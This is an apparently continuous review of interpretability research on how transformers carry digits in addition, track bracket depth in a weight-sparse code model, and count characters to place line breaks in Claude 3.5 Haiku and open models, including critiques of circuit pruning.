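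It is less clear where the model compares the digit sums with 10. Quirke and Barez think the heads that read the lower digit pairs do this, and suggest that the MLP then looks up the answer from 60 combinations of the three heads' results, though they acknowledge that they haven't proved the lookup experimentally. If the heads attend to each pair with nearly fixed weights, they can't compute the carry alone, so the MLP must do at least part of the comparison.

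The one-layer model can add 45 + 55 but not 445 + 555, where the carry has to pass through several columns. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to use the units digits to work out the first digit it writes. For example, 555 + 444 is 0999 in the model's format and 555 + 445 is 1000, so increasing the last digit of one input by one changes every digit of the answer.

Quirke, Neo and Barez later trained 46 models, nearly all with two or more layers, and added extra examples of long carries to the training data. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million problems. In all 27 of the accurate models that could add, Quirke and colleagues found the same basic algorithm. It labels each column 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U if its digits sum to 9 and the outcome depends on the next column to the right. To resolve a U, the algorithm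 takes the label of that next column:

| Sum | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Carry out of the hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555 + 444 | U | U | 0 | 0 |
| 555 + 445 | U | U | 1 | 1 |

(The units column has nothing to its right, so a sum of 9 there counts as 0.)

To trace the carry, Quirke and colleagues swapped activations between problems in four of the models. Changing only the carry that determined a digit changed exactly that digit, while control swaps did not. Several heads delivered the carry to the answer position, and no single one was necessary. When the researchers gradually blended the input that encodes the carry from one value to the other, the output changed as a step. In the models that both add and subtract, MLPs in the last layer produce this step after the heads have transported the carry. The researchers don't claim that any single head selects the column that decides the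 outcome.

Ablating components one at a time missed some redundant heads of this kind. Quirke and colleagues used ablation to find the important components of a six-digit model, then kept only those. The model kept most of its accuracy on addition but lost about half of its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers. Restoring roughly ten more components, mostly heads in the last layer, raised subtraction accuracy to at least 94 per cent. Three of the restored heads delivered the borrow, which is subtraction's equivalent of a carry. Swapping the outputs of all three always changed the digit, but swapping any one of them had almost no effect. In an eight-digit model, a single head delivered the borrow. The researchers tested only one training run for each model, so the difference may not be due to the number of digits.

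Ordinary training may produce duplication that the task doesn't require. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained small four-layer models on two-digit addition, with and without a penalty on the number of attention connections. The ordinary model spread information about each digit over all positions. The penalised model also got the sums right, but with few enough connections for the researchers to follow the calculation. In their method, each connection has a gate that is either open or closed, with the probability of being open given by a sigmoid of the dot product between query and key. A closed gate removes the connection completely.

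### Carrying in language models

Evidence that general language models carry in the same way is weaker. Kruthoff examined Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr, three 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Each had many heads that matched up corresponding digits. Removing the two most important of these heads from Llemma reduced its accuracy on four-digit addition from 87 to 30 per cent. From about layer 15 onwards, Llemma's activations separated digit sums below 10 from the rest, and sums that needed a carry from those that didn't. Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive. Accuracy could have dropped because the removed heads supply the digits, whether or not the model has a separate mechanism for carrying.

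Later work suggests that pretrained language models do arithmetic by other methods. According to *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that these models use many MLP rules, each covering a particular range of inputs, and have no circuit dedicated to moving carries. Quirke and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model adds by combining lookup tables with estimates of the answer's size. They do not claim that the algorithm in their small models transfers to large ones.

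## Averaging and then thresholding to track bracket depth

In the addition models, heads mostly bring digits and carries together, and in several of them an MLP produces the step. A small model of Python code instead uses two attention heads. One averages a signal over the text, and the other, two layers later, turns the average into a yes or no that determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or "]]". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports this circuit in a model trained at OpenAI to be easier to understand than an ordinary transformer.

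### Sparse training and pruning

Nearly all the weights of an ordinary transformer are nonzero, so each neuron connects to every channel (vector entry) of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues wanted each neuron to have only a few connections, so after every training step they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense model, which has no limit on the number of nonzero weights, and tightened the limit over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

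To find the circuit for a task, a pruning program searches for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task to a fixed standard. A node is a single neuron, a single entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. The program freezes every other node at its average activation over the training data, which amounts to ablating almost the whole model at once.

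Across 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, performance on the tasks collapsed.

### From opening brackets to a yes or no

In the bracket task, the prompt stops just before the end of a list. The model should predict a single closing bracket if the list is flat and a double one if the last item is itself a list.

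The token for an opening bracket has an embedding that writes to three channels of the residual stream, which act as bracket detectors. In layer 2, head 125 adds these three signals together in one entry of its value vector. The head's query is nearly zero and its keys are the same at every position, so all its attention scores are about equal and softmax gives each of n tokens a weight of about 1/n. Apart from a constant factor, the head therefore writes

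average = number of opening brackets ÷ number of tokens so far

This average goes into channel 1249. In layer 4, head 80 uses that channel as its query, and its scores compete with a strong attention sink. In this model, the sink is a learned number for each head rather than a token. This number enters the softmax denominator alongside the exponentials of the scores, and the attention that goes to it adds nothing to the head's output.

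In a flat list, head 80's scores are far below the sink's, and the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list, its scores are far above the sink's, and it writes a positive value to channel 1079, which makes the double bracket more likely. Its total weight on the text follows the sigmoid for content against a sink, with the average as the input. Head 125's attention is thus nearly constant and its output varies gradually, while head 80 applies the threshold.

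The numbers in the next table are invented. They assume that head 80 has a threshold of 0.18 and a gain of 100.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Head 80's weight on the text | Closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.004 | Single (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.999 | Double (right) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | 0.004 | Single (wrong) |
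| Flat list after a two-token comment with an opening bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.88 | Double (wrong) |

Head 80 receives the same average from two brackets in 16 tokens as from one bracket in 8. Its threshold also falls as the text gets longer, as with any fixed sink, but not by enough to compensate. With a gain of 100, doubling the length lowers the threshold only from 0.18 to about 0.173, while it halves the average for the same number of brackets.

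A fixed threshold t works only for a limited range of lengths. A flat list of n tokens has an average of 1/n, so the model classifies it correctly only when n is greater than 1/t. A nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 2/n, so the model classifies it correctly only when n is less than 2/t. For a threshold of 0.18, these limits are 5.6 and 11.1 tokens. The upper limit is twice the lower one for any threshold.

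The average falls less in nested lists with many short rows, since every row adds an opening bracket. If each row takes five tokens, one of them an opening bracket, the average never falls below 0.20, however many rows there are.

Gao and colleagues call the quantity in channel 1249 "list depth", but their description of the circuit has no term for closing brackets. A list whose first row is closed and second row is still open has a depth of two but contains three opening brackets. According to their description, the head measures how common opening brackets are, which correlates with depth in the task's prompts but not in all code.

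### Fooling the model on purpose

The two wrong answers in the table correspond to errors that Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit and then produced. To produce one, they put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list. The extra brackets raised the average, and the model closed the list with a double bracket.

Gao and colleagues also made a nested list very long. The full, unpruned model then failed to predict the double bracket. The researchers call this context dilution and report that the errors tracked the strength of channel 1249. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

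This is good evidence for the averaging, because the predictions concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit. It is weaker evidence that head 80 applies the threshold, because the same comment and long lists would also fool the model if an MLP compared the average with a limit. To test whether head 80 applies the threshold, a researcher could vary channel 1249 only in the input to the head's query and plot the head's attention weight on the text.

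The dense models' failure also has more than one possible explanation. They may average bracket signals too, but Veličković and colleagues showed that softmax attention tends to spread out on long inputs whatever the task, so a dense model that attends directly to the relevant brackets could also fail. The comment trick could help distinguish these explanations, because a stray bracket in a comment would affect an averaging head but should not affect a head that picks out the brackets of the current list. Gao and colleagues report only that the long-list failure carries over to dense models.

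Their description also implies that, if closing brackets don't cancel opening ones, a complete list earlier in the file should raise the average just as an unmatched bracket does. A model that still answered correctly after several complete lists would need some way to subtract closed brackets or ignore old ones.

### How much the drawing leaves out

The circuit as drawn has seven nodes and four edges, where an edge is one nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that the model counts this way on the task's prompts. They express more confidence in another sparse model's circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

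One reason for the difference is that the parts of the bracket circuit have more connections outside their circuit. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace without prompts designed for the task.

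Gao and colleagues also simplified their drawing of the circuit by hand. Attention in layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, apparently amplifying what layer 2 wrote. One of its heads repeats the averaging and another copies the earlier result. To check that this was duplication, they replaced layer 3's contribution to the channel with a linear function of layer 2's. The model's loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. They then left layer 3 out of the drawing and scaled up layer 2's signal to compensate.

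Gao and colleagues did the same with an MLP near the end of the model, which reads channel 1079 and helps produce the final answer. Among the parts they left out are 11 attention channels, 48 MLP neurons and 1,217 edges. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide real computation if applied freely, though they judge it harmless here.

Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test than ablation. In causal scrubbing, a researcher first states what each node represents. Replacing a node's activation with one from another input shouldn't then worsen the model's performance, as long as the two activations supposedly represent the same thing. If a node supposedly doesn't matter, the replacement can come from any input, whereas Gao and colleagues froze such nodes at their average activation.

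### Whether pruning finds what the full model does

In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme replicated the main results and argued that a pruned circuit can be easy to interpret but unfaithful to the full model's computation. The researcher trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

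The sparse models had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks. On punctuation, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, so the replication supports Gao and colleagues on the two points they had measured or inspected most directly.

The researcher then checked the circuits against the models they came from, and found four kinds of mismatch:

- Pruning could find a circuit for a task that makes no sense. The researcher asked for "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, while the real pronoun task took about 10 nodes.
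- In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every word.
- Some nodes changed their meaning. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names after pruning.
- Pruned circuits could generalise differently. The researcher pruned the "him" or "her" task using only sentences about a man and a woman. On sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none.

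The last mismatch arose because pruning often kept only a shortcut. When the two people always differ in gender, a circuit can output the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person, without using any information about the first. The full model must have used a better method.

Normalisation may account for some of the circuits' apparent success. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer and before the final prediction. When pruning removes most of the signals, this rescaling magnifies the few that remain, so a small contribution towards the right answer can determine the prediction. When the researcher held the scaling factors at their values in the full model, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Holding them there improved generalisation in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one.

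None of these tests covered the bracket circuit. Unlike the original, the replication set pruned nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their average values. The researcher later thought using averages might have been more faithful, though it would have produced circuits of about 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name.

The mismatch in attention patterns matters most for head 125. If pruning sets a head's queries and keys to zero or to their averages, the scores become equal and the head attends equally to all tokens. Uniform attention in a pruned circuit may therefore be a by-product of the pruning. The head in the pronoun circuit still worked because its values were large only at names. The value entry in head 125 is likewise large only at opening brackets. Gao and colleagues don't say whether they measured head 125's near-zero query in the full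 model or the pruned one.

The long-list experiment partly addresses this worry, since the full model failed in the way averaging predicts. In the pronoun experiments, by contrast, the circuit and the full model stopped behaving alike as soon as the inputs changed. A more direct check would be to give head 125 exactly equal attention weights in the full model and see whether the model's predictions on lists stay the same.

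Replies to the critique mostly accepted it. One participant, who worked on a related method, reported the similar problem that a search that can ablate many nodes at once can choose nodes whose effects cancel, and so reach almost any result with a small circuit. The participant recommended ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, because a faithful circuit should keep working whichever of those nodes are missing.

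### Explaining one weight at a time

Ablating a single weight avoids that kind of cancellation because the rest of the model stays intact. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used this approach to study when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model. This second model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the places had in common, such as "the current token is a digit".

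To score a function, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim kept the weight only where the function returned true. For a good function, this should undo at least 75 per cent of the damage caused by removing the weight everywhere. Keeping the weight only where the function returned false should undo at most 25 per cent. They rejected any function that was true at more than half of the positions, since it could succeed by being broad. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a function that passed on text the language model hadn't seen.

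| Model | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models come from the researcher who wrote the critique. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a shorter account of the work for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives ranges of 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which match the middle column. The stricter test lowers the rates for all four models, but far more for the dense ones.

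The results support weight-sparse training in general, but they are only indirect evidence about the bracket circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim took their sample from the MLPs, while the bracket circuit consists almost entirely of attention. Their functions also use only a few neighbouring tokens, and can't easily express a condition such as being inside a nested list.

One weight in the quotation circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. When the functions could use only the current token, the best score for this weight was −0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens. Bracket depth can depend on a token much further back, so a weight with a clear role in tracking it could still fail the test.

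If layer 3 repeats much of what layer 2 does, as in the bracket circuit, removing one weight from either layer may change little. The test would then find no clear pattern, even if the two layers together are essential. A weight that passes the test has an explanation of when it matters, but not of what it computes.

### Averaging in older bracket models

Researchers have found averaging heads in models trained only on brackets. In 2022, one group used causal scrubbing to test an explanation of a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two heads each, and every position can attend to every other. It classified random strings correctly 99.99 per cent of the time.

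According to the group, a head in the first layer computes, for each position, the fraction of parentheses from there to the end that are opening ones. In a balanced string, this fraction is exactly one half for the whole string and at most one half for every stretch that runs to the end. MLPs in the first two layers check the stretches, and a head in the third layer then attends to positions that fail. That head's attention depends sharply on the input, but the MLPs have already made the comparison, whereas in the weight-sparse model head 80 makes the comparison itself.

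The boundary stays at one half whatever the string's length, because equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses always give the same share. The margin shrinks as strings get longer, though. Two more opening than closing parentheses give a share of 0.625 in a string of 8, but only 0.525 in a string of 40. Gao and colleagues' model has a harder task because it must distinguish one opening bracket from two, and dividing by the length moves that boundary.

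The group scored its explanations on a scale where 100 per cent is the loss of the intact model and 0 per cent is the loss when its outputs are shuffled among the strings. A simple explanation scored 88 per cent, and a version in which two of the heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis scored 93 per cent. A more detailed account of how the model represents the information scored 72 per cent.

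These scores look better than they are, because a baseline that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent, roughly the share of strings that were balanced, would score about 87 per cent on the same scale. The group acknowledged that its most detailed version did worse than this baseline. It argued that the result was still meaningful, because causal scrubbing keeps the model's confident outputs and so penalises errors heavily.

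A 2023 theoretical analysis of Dyck languages explains why averaging works for brackets, and why attention patterns alone are poor evidence of how a model processes them. Dyck languages consist of correctly nested strings of brackets, often of several types. Suppose a head reads each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. If it attends uniformly to the string (()(, the completed pair in the middle cancels out, and the head outputs (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, which is the depth of two divided by the length of four.

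The pair cancels only because its two brackets have equal weight. If the head gave the opening bracket a weight of 0.3 and the closing one 0.2, a remainder of 0.1 would stay in the output as though a bracket were still open. The analysis generalises this into a balance condition, under which the contributions of matched brackets must cancel. Uniform attention and many other patterns can meet this condition. A single layer's attention can even be close to random while the whole network still solves the task.

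The experiments in the same study support this. Standard training usually didn't produce models that attend to the most recent unmatched bracket, although many people would expect this pattern and the head in Friedman and colleagues' bracket model mostly follows it. Models whose attention came closer to the balance condition generalised better, and penalising imbalance during training improved their performance on longer strings.

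Gao and colleagues studied the bracket task in only one trained network, so that network's near-uniform attention may be one solution among several. Another network with the same architecture and data could learn to close lists equally well using a head that weights brackets unevenly, and it might then fail on different inputs.

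## Counting characters in a line of text in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The average that the weight-sparse model uses to judge bracket depth falls as the text gets longer. To break lines at a fixed width, a model must keep a count that doesn't weaken like this and compare it with a limit that varies between documents. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does both, and their study is the clearest published case of threshold-like heads in a production model.

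### The task

Emails, source code and court rulings often wrap their lines at a fixed width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the limit from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space. Its input is a list of tokens that aren't labelled with their lengths.

In the researchers' main example, the line limit is 50 characters, and the current line is 42 characters long after the word "called". The next word, "aluminum" with a full stop, needs ten more characters including the space before it, so the model predicts a line break.

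Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed its line breaks and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, always breaking between words. The model could infer the width limit from the lengths of earlier lines. For example, when the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, the first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34. Adding a space and "fathers" would have made 42, so the limit is at most 41. The second line has exactly 40, so the limit must be 40 or 41. The researchers didn't establish how closely the model follows this reasoning, or how it combines the lengths of several earlier lines. By the third line, the model predicts line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width they tested.

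### Heads that count

The count starts in the model's first layer, layer 0, where several heads use the last line break as an attention sink. For the first few tokens of a line, each of these heads puts nearly all of its attention on the line break. It then spreads its attention over a limited window of recent tokens, and the line break's share falls. The heads differ in how many tokens pass before this happens.

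Gurnee and colleagues analyse one of these heads, L0H1 (head 1 in layer 0). For about the first 4 tokens of a line, it attends to the preceding line break. After that, it spreads its attention over the previous 4 to 8 tokens. Each character count is represented by a direction in the residual stream, and the head's output strengthens some of these directions and weakens others.

| What L0H1 attends to | Effect of its output |
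|---|---|
| Only the line break | Raises counts of 5–20, lowers 30–80 |
| Only other tokens | Raises counts around 40 |
| Other tokens, mostly under 4 characters | Also raises 10–35 and lowers counts above 40 |
| Other tokens, mostly 5 characters or more | Does the opposite |

The first two rows rely on the average length of a token, taken as five characters including spaces. While the head attends only to the line break, the line has at most about three tokens, or 15 characters. Once the head has stopped attending to the line break, the line has about eight tokens, or 40 characters. In between, the output is an attention-weighted mixture of the two. The last two rows correct the estimate for the length of the tokens in the window. Unlike most attention sinks, this one carries information, because attending to it indicates a short line.

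L0H1's attention weight on the line break falls in a step as the number of tokens since the line break grows. The growing number of other tokens can't by itself explain so steep a fall. If the line break had a fixed score and every other token had the same lower score, the line break's weight would drop from 90 to 10 per cent only when the number of other tokens had grown 81-fold. L0H1's weight goes from one level to the other as that number roughly doubles, so the head's scores must also depend on distance from the line break. Because L0H1 is in the first layer, no earlier layer could have produced the step, so it arises in the head's own attention.

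A head like this can tell a short line from a longer one, but beyond about eight tokens its attention pattern stops changing. Other heads, which switch later, cover the rest of the line. Suppose that three invented heads each move their attention off the line break at a steady rate, the first between 4 and 8 tokens, the second between 8 and 16, and the third between 16 and 32. With an average of 4.5 characters per token, their weights on the line break would be:

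| Tokens since line break | Characters | First head | Second head | Third head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 27 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 54 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 24 | 108 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each head is nearly a two-way classifier, but the three weights together identify the position in the line. If each head writes in its own direction, the sum of their outputs changes direction whenever one head finishes switching and the next begins, so it traces a bent path as the line grows. Gurnee and colleagues found this in the real model, where the average output of each layer-0 head lies close to a straight line and the sum of the outputs follows a curve.

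In principle, one head could count characters alone. The researchers describe a construction in which every token since the line break receives the same small attention weight, α, and the line break receives the rest. If the length of each token's value vector equals the token's character count, the output is α times the total character count. But the attention runs out after 1/α tokens, so a line of 150 characters (about 33 tokens) would need an α of at most 0.03. Each new token would then move at most 3 per cent of the attention, whereas L0H1 moves about 25 per cent per token in the range where it switches. Several heads with narrow ranges can therefore register each token much more strongly than one head with a wide range.

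To test how accurately the heads' outputs represent the character count, the researchers added the outputs together and took the count whose direction best matched the sum. With the five main heads in layer 0, this estimate had an R² of 0.93 (1 is a perfect fit). With 11 heads from the first two layers, it rose to 0.97. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, these figures would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7 characters. The layer-1 heads repeat the procedure but can also use the layer-0 estimate, which they seem to refine.

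This analysis leaves out MLPs because attention heads had about four times as much effect on the count, so it covers most of the counting but not all of it.

### Why the model doesn't store the count as one number

After layer 1, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the residual stream vector's entries, fitted to predict the count) achieves an R² of 0.985. However, when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line along one direction. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the averages.

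The researchers give two reasons why a curve works better. The first is about comparing the count with the line width. Let i be the number of characters so far and L the width. If a head's query and key each contained only one number, the attention score would be a product of the form

score = (a·i + b) × (c·L + d)

For a given width L, this score is linear in i, so nothing marks the point where i gets close to L. In the simplest version, the score is i × L. After 35 characters, a line of width 40 has 5 remaining and a score of 1,400, while a line of width 80 has 45 remaining and a score of 2,800. Any cut-off low enough to detect the end of the first line would also be passed near the middle of the second. This is what the researchers mean by saying that a one-dimensional count has no natural threshold under a dot product.

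On a circle, the comparison is easy. If the query is (cos wi, sin wi) and the key is (cos w(L − e), sin w(L − e)), where w is the angle between neighbouring counts and e is a fixed offset, then

score = cos(w(L − i − e))

The score now depends only on L − i, the number of characters remaining, and peaks when that number equals e. Changing e requires only a rotation, which a head's query and key matrices can perform.

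The argument about products rules out a one-dimensional query and key, but not a one-dimensional count in the residual stream. A head's queries and keys have many entries, so a model could store the count along one direction and still give the head a query of (i, 1) and a key of (1, −L), whose dot product is i − L. If the head could also attend to an attention sink, this score would produce an ordinary step at a fixed number of characters from the end of the line.

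The second reason, resolution, doesn't have this weakness. To decide whether a word fits, the model has to tell neighbouring counts apart despite noise. If 150 counts were well separated along a straight line, the vectors at one end would have to be very long. Normalisation makes this worse because it mainly preserves the vectors' directions, and the directions of points along a straight line span at most 180 degrees. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without making any vector much longer than the others.

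Extra dimensions also narrow the peak in the score. On a plain circle where 300 characters make a full turn, moving 10 characters from the peak lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.98. A curve with more bends gives a sharper peak, but the similarity between distant counts then rises and falls, which the researchers call ringing. Softmax suppresses these ripples because they are lower than the main peak.

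### Heads that detect the end of the line

Line-break tokens carry a representation of the width of the line they end. Later heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the current character count. The researchers found the first boundary head by tracing features. In QK attribution, its main feature pair was "the current count is 35–50" at the query and "the previous line had 40–60 characters" at the key.

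To see how the comparison works, the researchers trained one set of probes for every character count and another for every line width, then passed both sets through the head's query and key matrices. In the residual stream, the probe for each count is most similar to the probe for the same width, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After the head's matrices are applied, the probe for each count best matches the probe for a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

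The head effectively rotates one curve so that it lines up with the other at an offset. It attends most to the last line break when a certain number of characters remains in the line, whatever the line width. This requires a curve that the head's matrices can slide along itself. Curves built from sines and cosines have this property, and combinations of them fit the model's representation of the character count almost as well as any curve with the same number of dimensions could.

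The boundary head makes the comparison in its own QK circuit, but the result is a window instead of a step. A single window is ambiguous because the curve passes through the same height as it rises and as it falls. For instance, one head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining.

The model resolves the ambiguity with several boundary heads that have different offsets. They usually come in sets of about three, and several layers have such a set. In the set that the researchers examined most closely, the heads' outputs change most over different ranges:

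| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, as in layer 0, but the sum of the outputs forms a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted that producing this curve would require other boundary heads, and then found them.

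### Whether the next word fits

The boundary heads estimate how much room is left on the line without taking the next word into account. They activate boundary-detecting features about a third of the way through the model, and these features respond the same way whether the next word is "a" or "aluminum". The model later combines the remaining space with the length of the word it predicts to determine whether that word fits.

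Gurnee and colleagues looked at average activations about 90 per cent of the way through the model, for every combination of characters remaining and next-token length up to 15. The model represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so both remain readable when added together. The next token doesn't fit if it is longer than the remaining space, and in this arrangement a flat boundary separates the cases where it fits from those where it doesn't. A component could therefore decide whether the token fits by reading one direction and applying one threshold.

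The researchers took this boundary from the averages and tested it on real text, where its AUC was 0.91. This means that, 91 per cent of the time, a random place where a line break follows scores higher than a random place where one doesn't. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others from the model's wrong predictions about the next word.

Late in the model, some features activate only when the expected word is too long for the remaining space, and they raise the probability of a line break. Others activate when the word just fits, and they lower that probability. Unlike the boundary heads, these features depend sharply on length. Still, finding a boundary that works on the model's activations doesn't identify the component that applies it. The researchers say that something more must be involved when a word consists of several tokens, because the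 length of the next token is then a poor guide to whether the word fits.

### Ablations, interventions and illusions

To test whether the model uses these counts, Gurnee and colleagues set the character-count directions to zero in one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. Removing the two dimensions that encode the number of characters remaining had the same selective effect.

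They also changed the model's character counts by substituting average activations. In the "aluminum" example, they did this for the last two words of the line in three neighbouring early layers, keeping the two counts consistent with each other. Whether the model predicted "aluminum" or a line break depended on the substituted count, and altering only the six main dimensions was enough to produce this effect. Changing the estimate of the characters remaining also shifted the prediction.

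These experiments show that the model relies on the counts, but they don't test the individual heads, since other components could write the same directions. The researchers' "visual illusion" comes closest to testing particular heads.

While checking what else the counting heads do, the researchers noticed that heads which normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the characters @@ in git diffs, a format for showing changes to code. In a diff, it can make sense to restart the count at @@. When they inserted @@ into the "aluminum" prompt while keeping the line lengths the same, the heads split their attention between the line break and @@, and the model stopped predicting a line break.

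To test whether any odd pair of characters would do this, they inserted 180 different pairs in the same places. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break, originally 0.79, but left it as the top prediction. The few pairs that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as >> and }}. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to affect the prediction more.

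This correlation supports the account, but code symbols could also make the model less likely to treat the text as wrapped prose. Another of the researchers' tests is harder to explain that way. When they asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter, inserting @@ changed its answer, and the outcome depended on how much text came after the @@, as expected if the heads restarted their count there.

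### What the averages can and can't hide

Most of the published curves are averages over many prompts, which can make a narrow window look wide. Probes trained after layer 1 are off by about 5 characters on average. If the model's own estimate of the count is off by a similar amount, a boundary head whose window has a standard deviation of 3 characters when plotted against that estimate would show a standard deviation of about 6 when plotted against the true count. The heads may therefore be more selective than they appear in these curves.

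Averaging can't have produced the window shape itself. If a head's attention rose towards the end of the line and stayed high in every prompt, the average would stay high too. The probe comparison through the query and key matrices also shows a peak, without any averaging of attention weights. The paper includes attention patterns from individual prompts with different line widths, in which the counting heads switch away from the line break at different distances.

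The curves describe the heads' behaviour only in wrapped prose. One of the heads that measure line width does so with help from counting heads in the layer before it. Luger and colleagues found that this head links the parts of years up to 1986.

### Repetitions in open models

Only Anthropic can inspect the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, so the 2026 replications use open models. They support the findings about how the count is represented more firmly than those about what individual heads do.

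T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested five model families on documents wrapped at 150 characters. It measured how often the models predicted line breaks correctly and how well a linear probe could read the character count at the best layer.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
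| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

Pythia-410m does far better than the largest GPT-2, which has several times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the results. T-Tech suggests that the difference lies in the training data. Of the two Pythia models, the smaller gets far fewer line breaks right, yet the probe recovers the count from it slightly better. A readable count is therefore weak evidence of a working mechanism.

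In the models that predict line breaks well, the average activations again form a curve. Three dimensions capture most of it, compared with six in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the count is easiest to read several layers later. The curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character lines in the test. Since all the lines had the same width, the experiment can't show whether this period is a property of the model or a result of the range of counts used.

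Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used causal tests to show that Llama-3.1-8B also depends on the curve. Removing the three main dimensions of the count at layer 5 made the model misplace line breaks by many more characters, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

Todd and colleagues then tested whether a cleaner curve would improve the model. Its line breaks missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. Training it to match an ideal helix at layer 5, with no feedback on its predictions, reduced the error to 7.3. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error barely fell, to 12.9. Copying activations from later layers recovered much of the improvement. The model needs the count at layer 5, but its mistakes seem to depend largely on what happens to the count in later layers. The study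 didn't examine individual heads.

The closest match to the boundary heads is in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026). The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length ending in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Replacing the internal representation of the target length with one for a shorter target made the model favour the final word earlier, but only up to layer 18. After that layer, the model no longer used the information at its original position, so heads in layer 18 must have read it.

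Three heads in that layer respond noticeably to the target length. One peaks fairly early in the sentence, another responds from the middle onwards, and the third peaks just before the end. Their combined output rises smoothly as the sentence approaches the target length, rather than jumping at the target. The curves are medians over many sentences, plotted against the fraction of the sentence completed, so they don't show how sharply a head responds in a single sentence.

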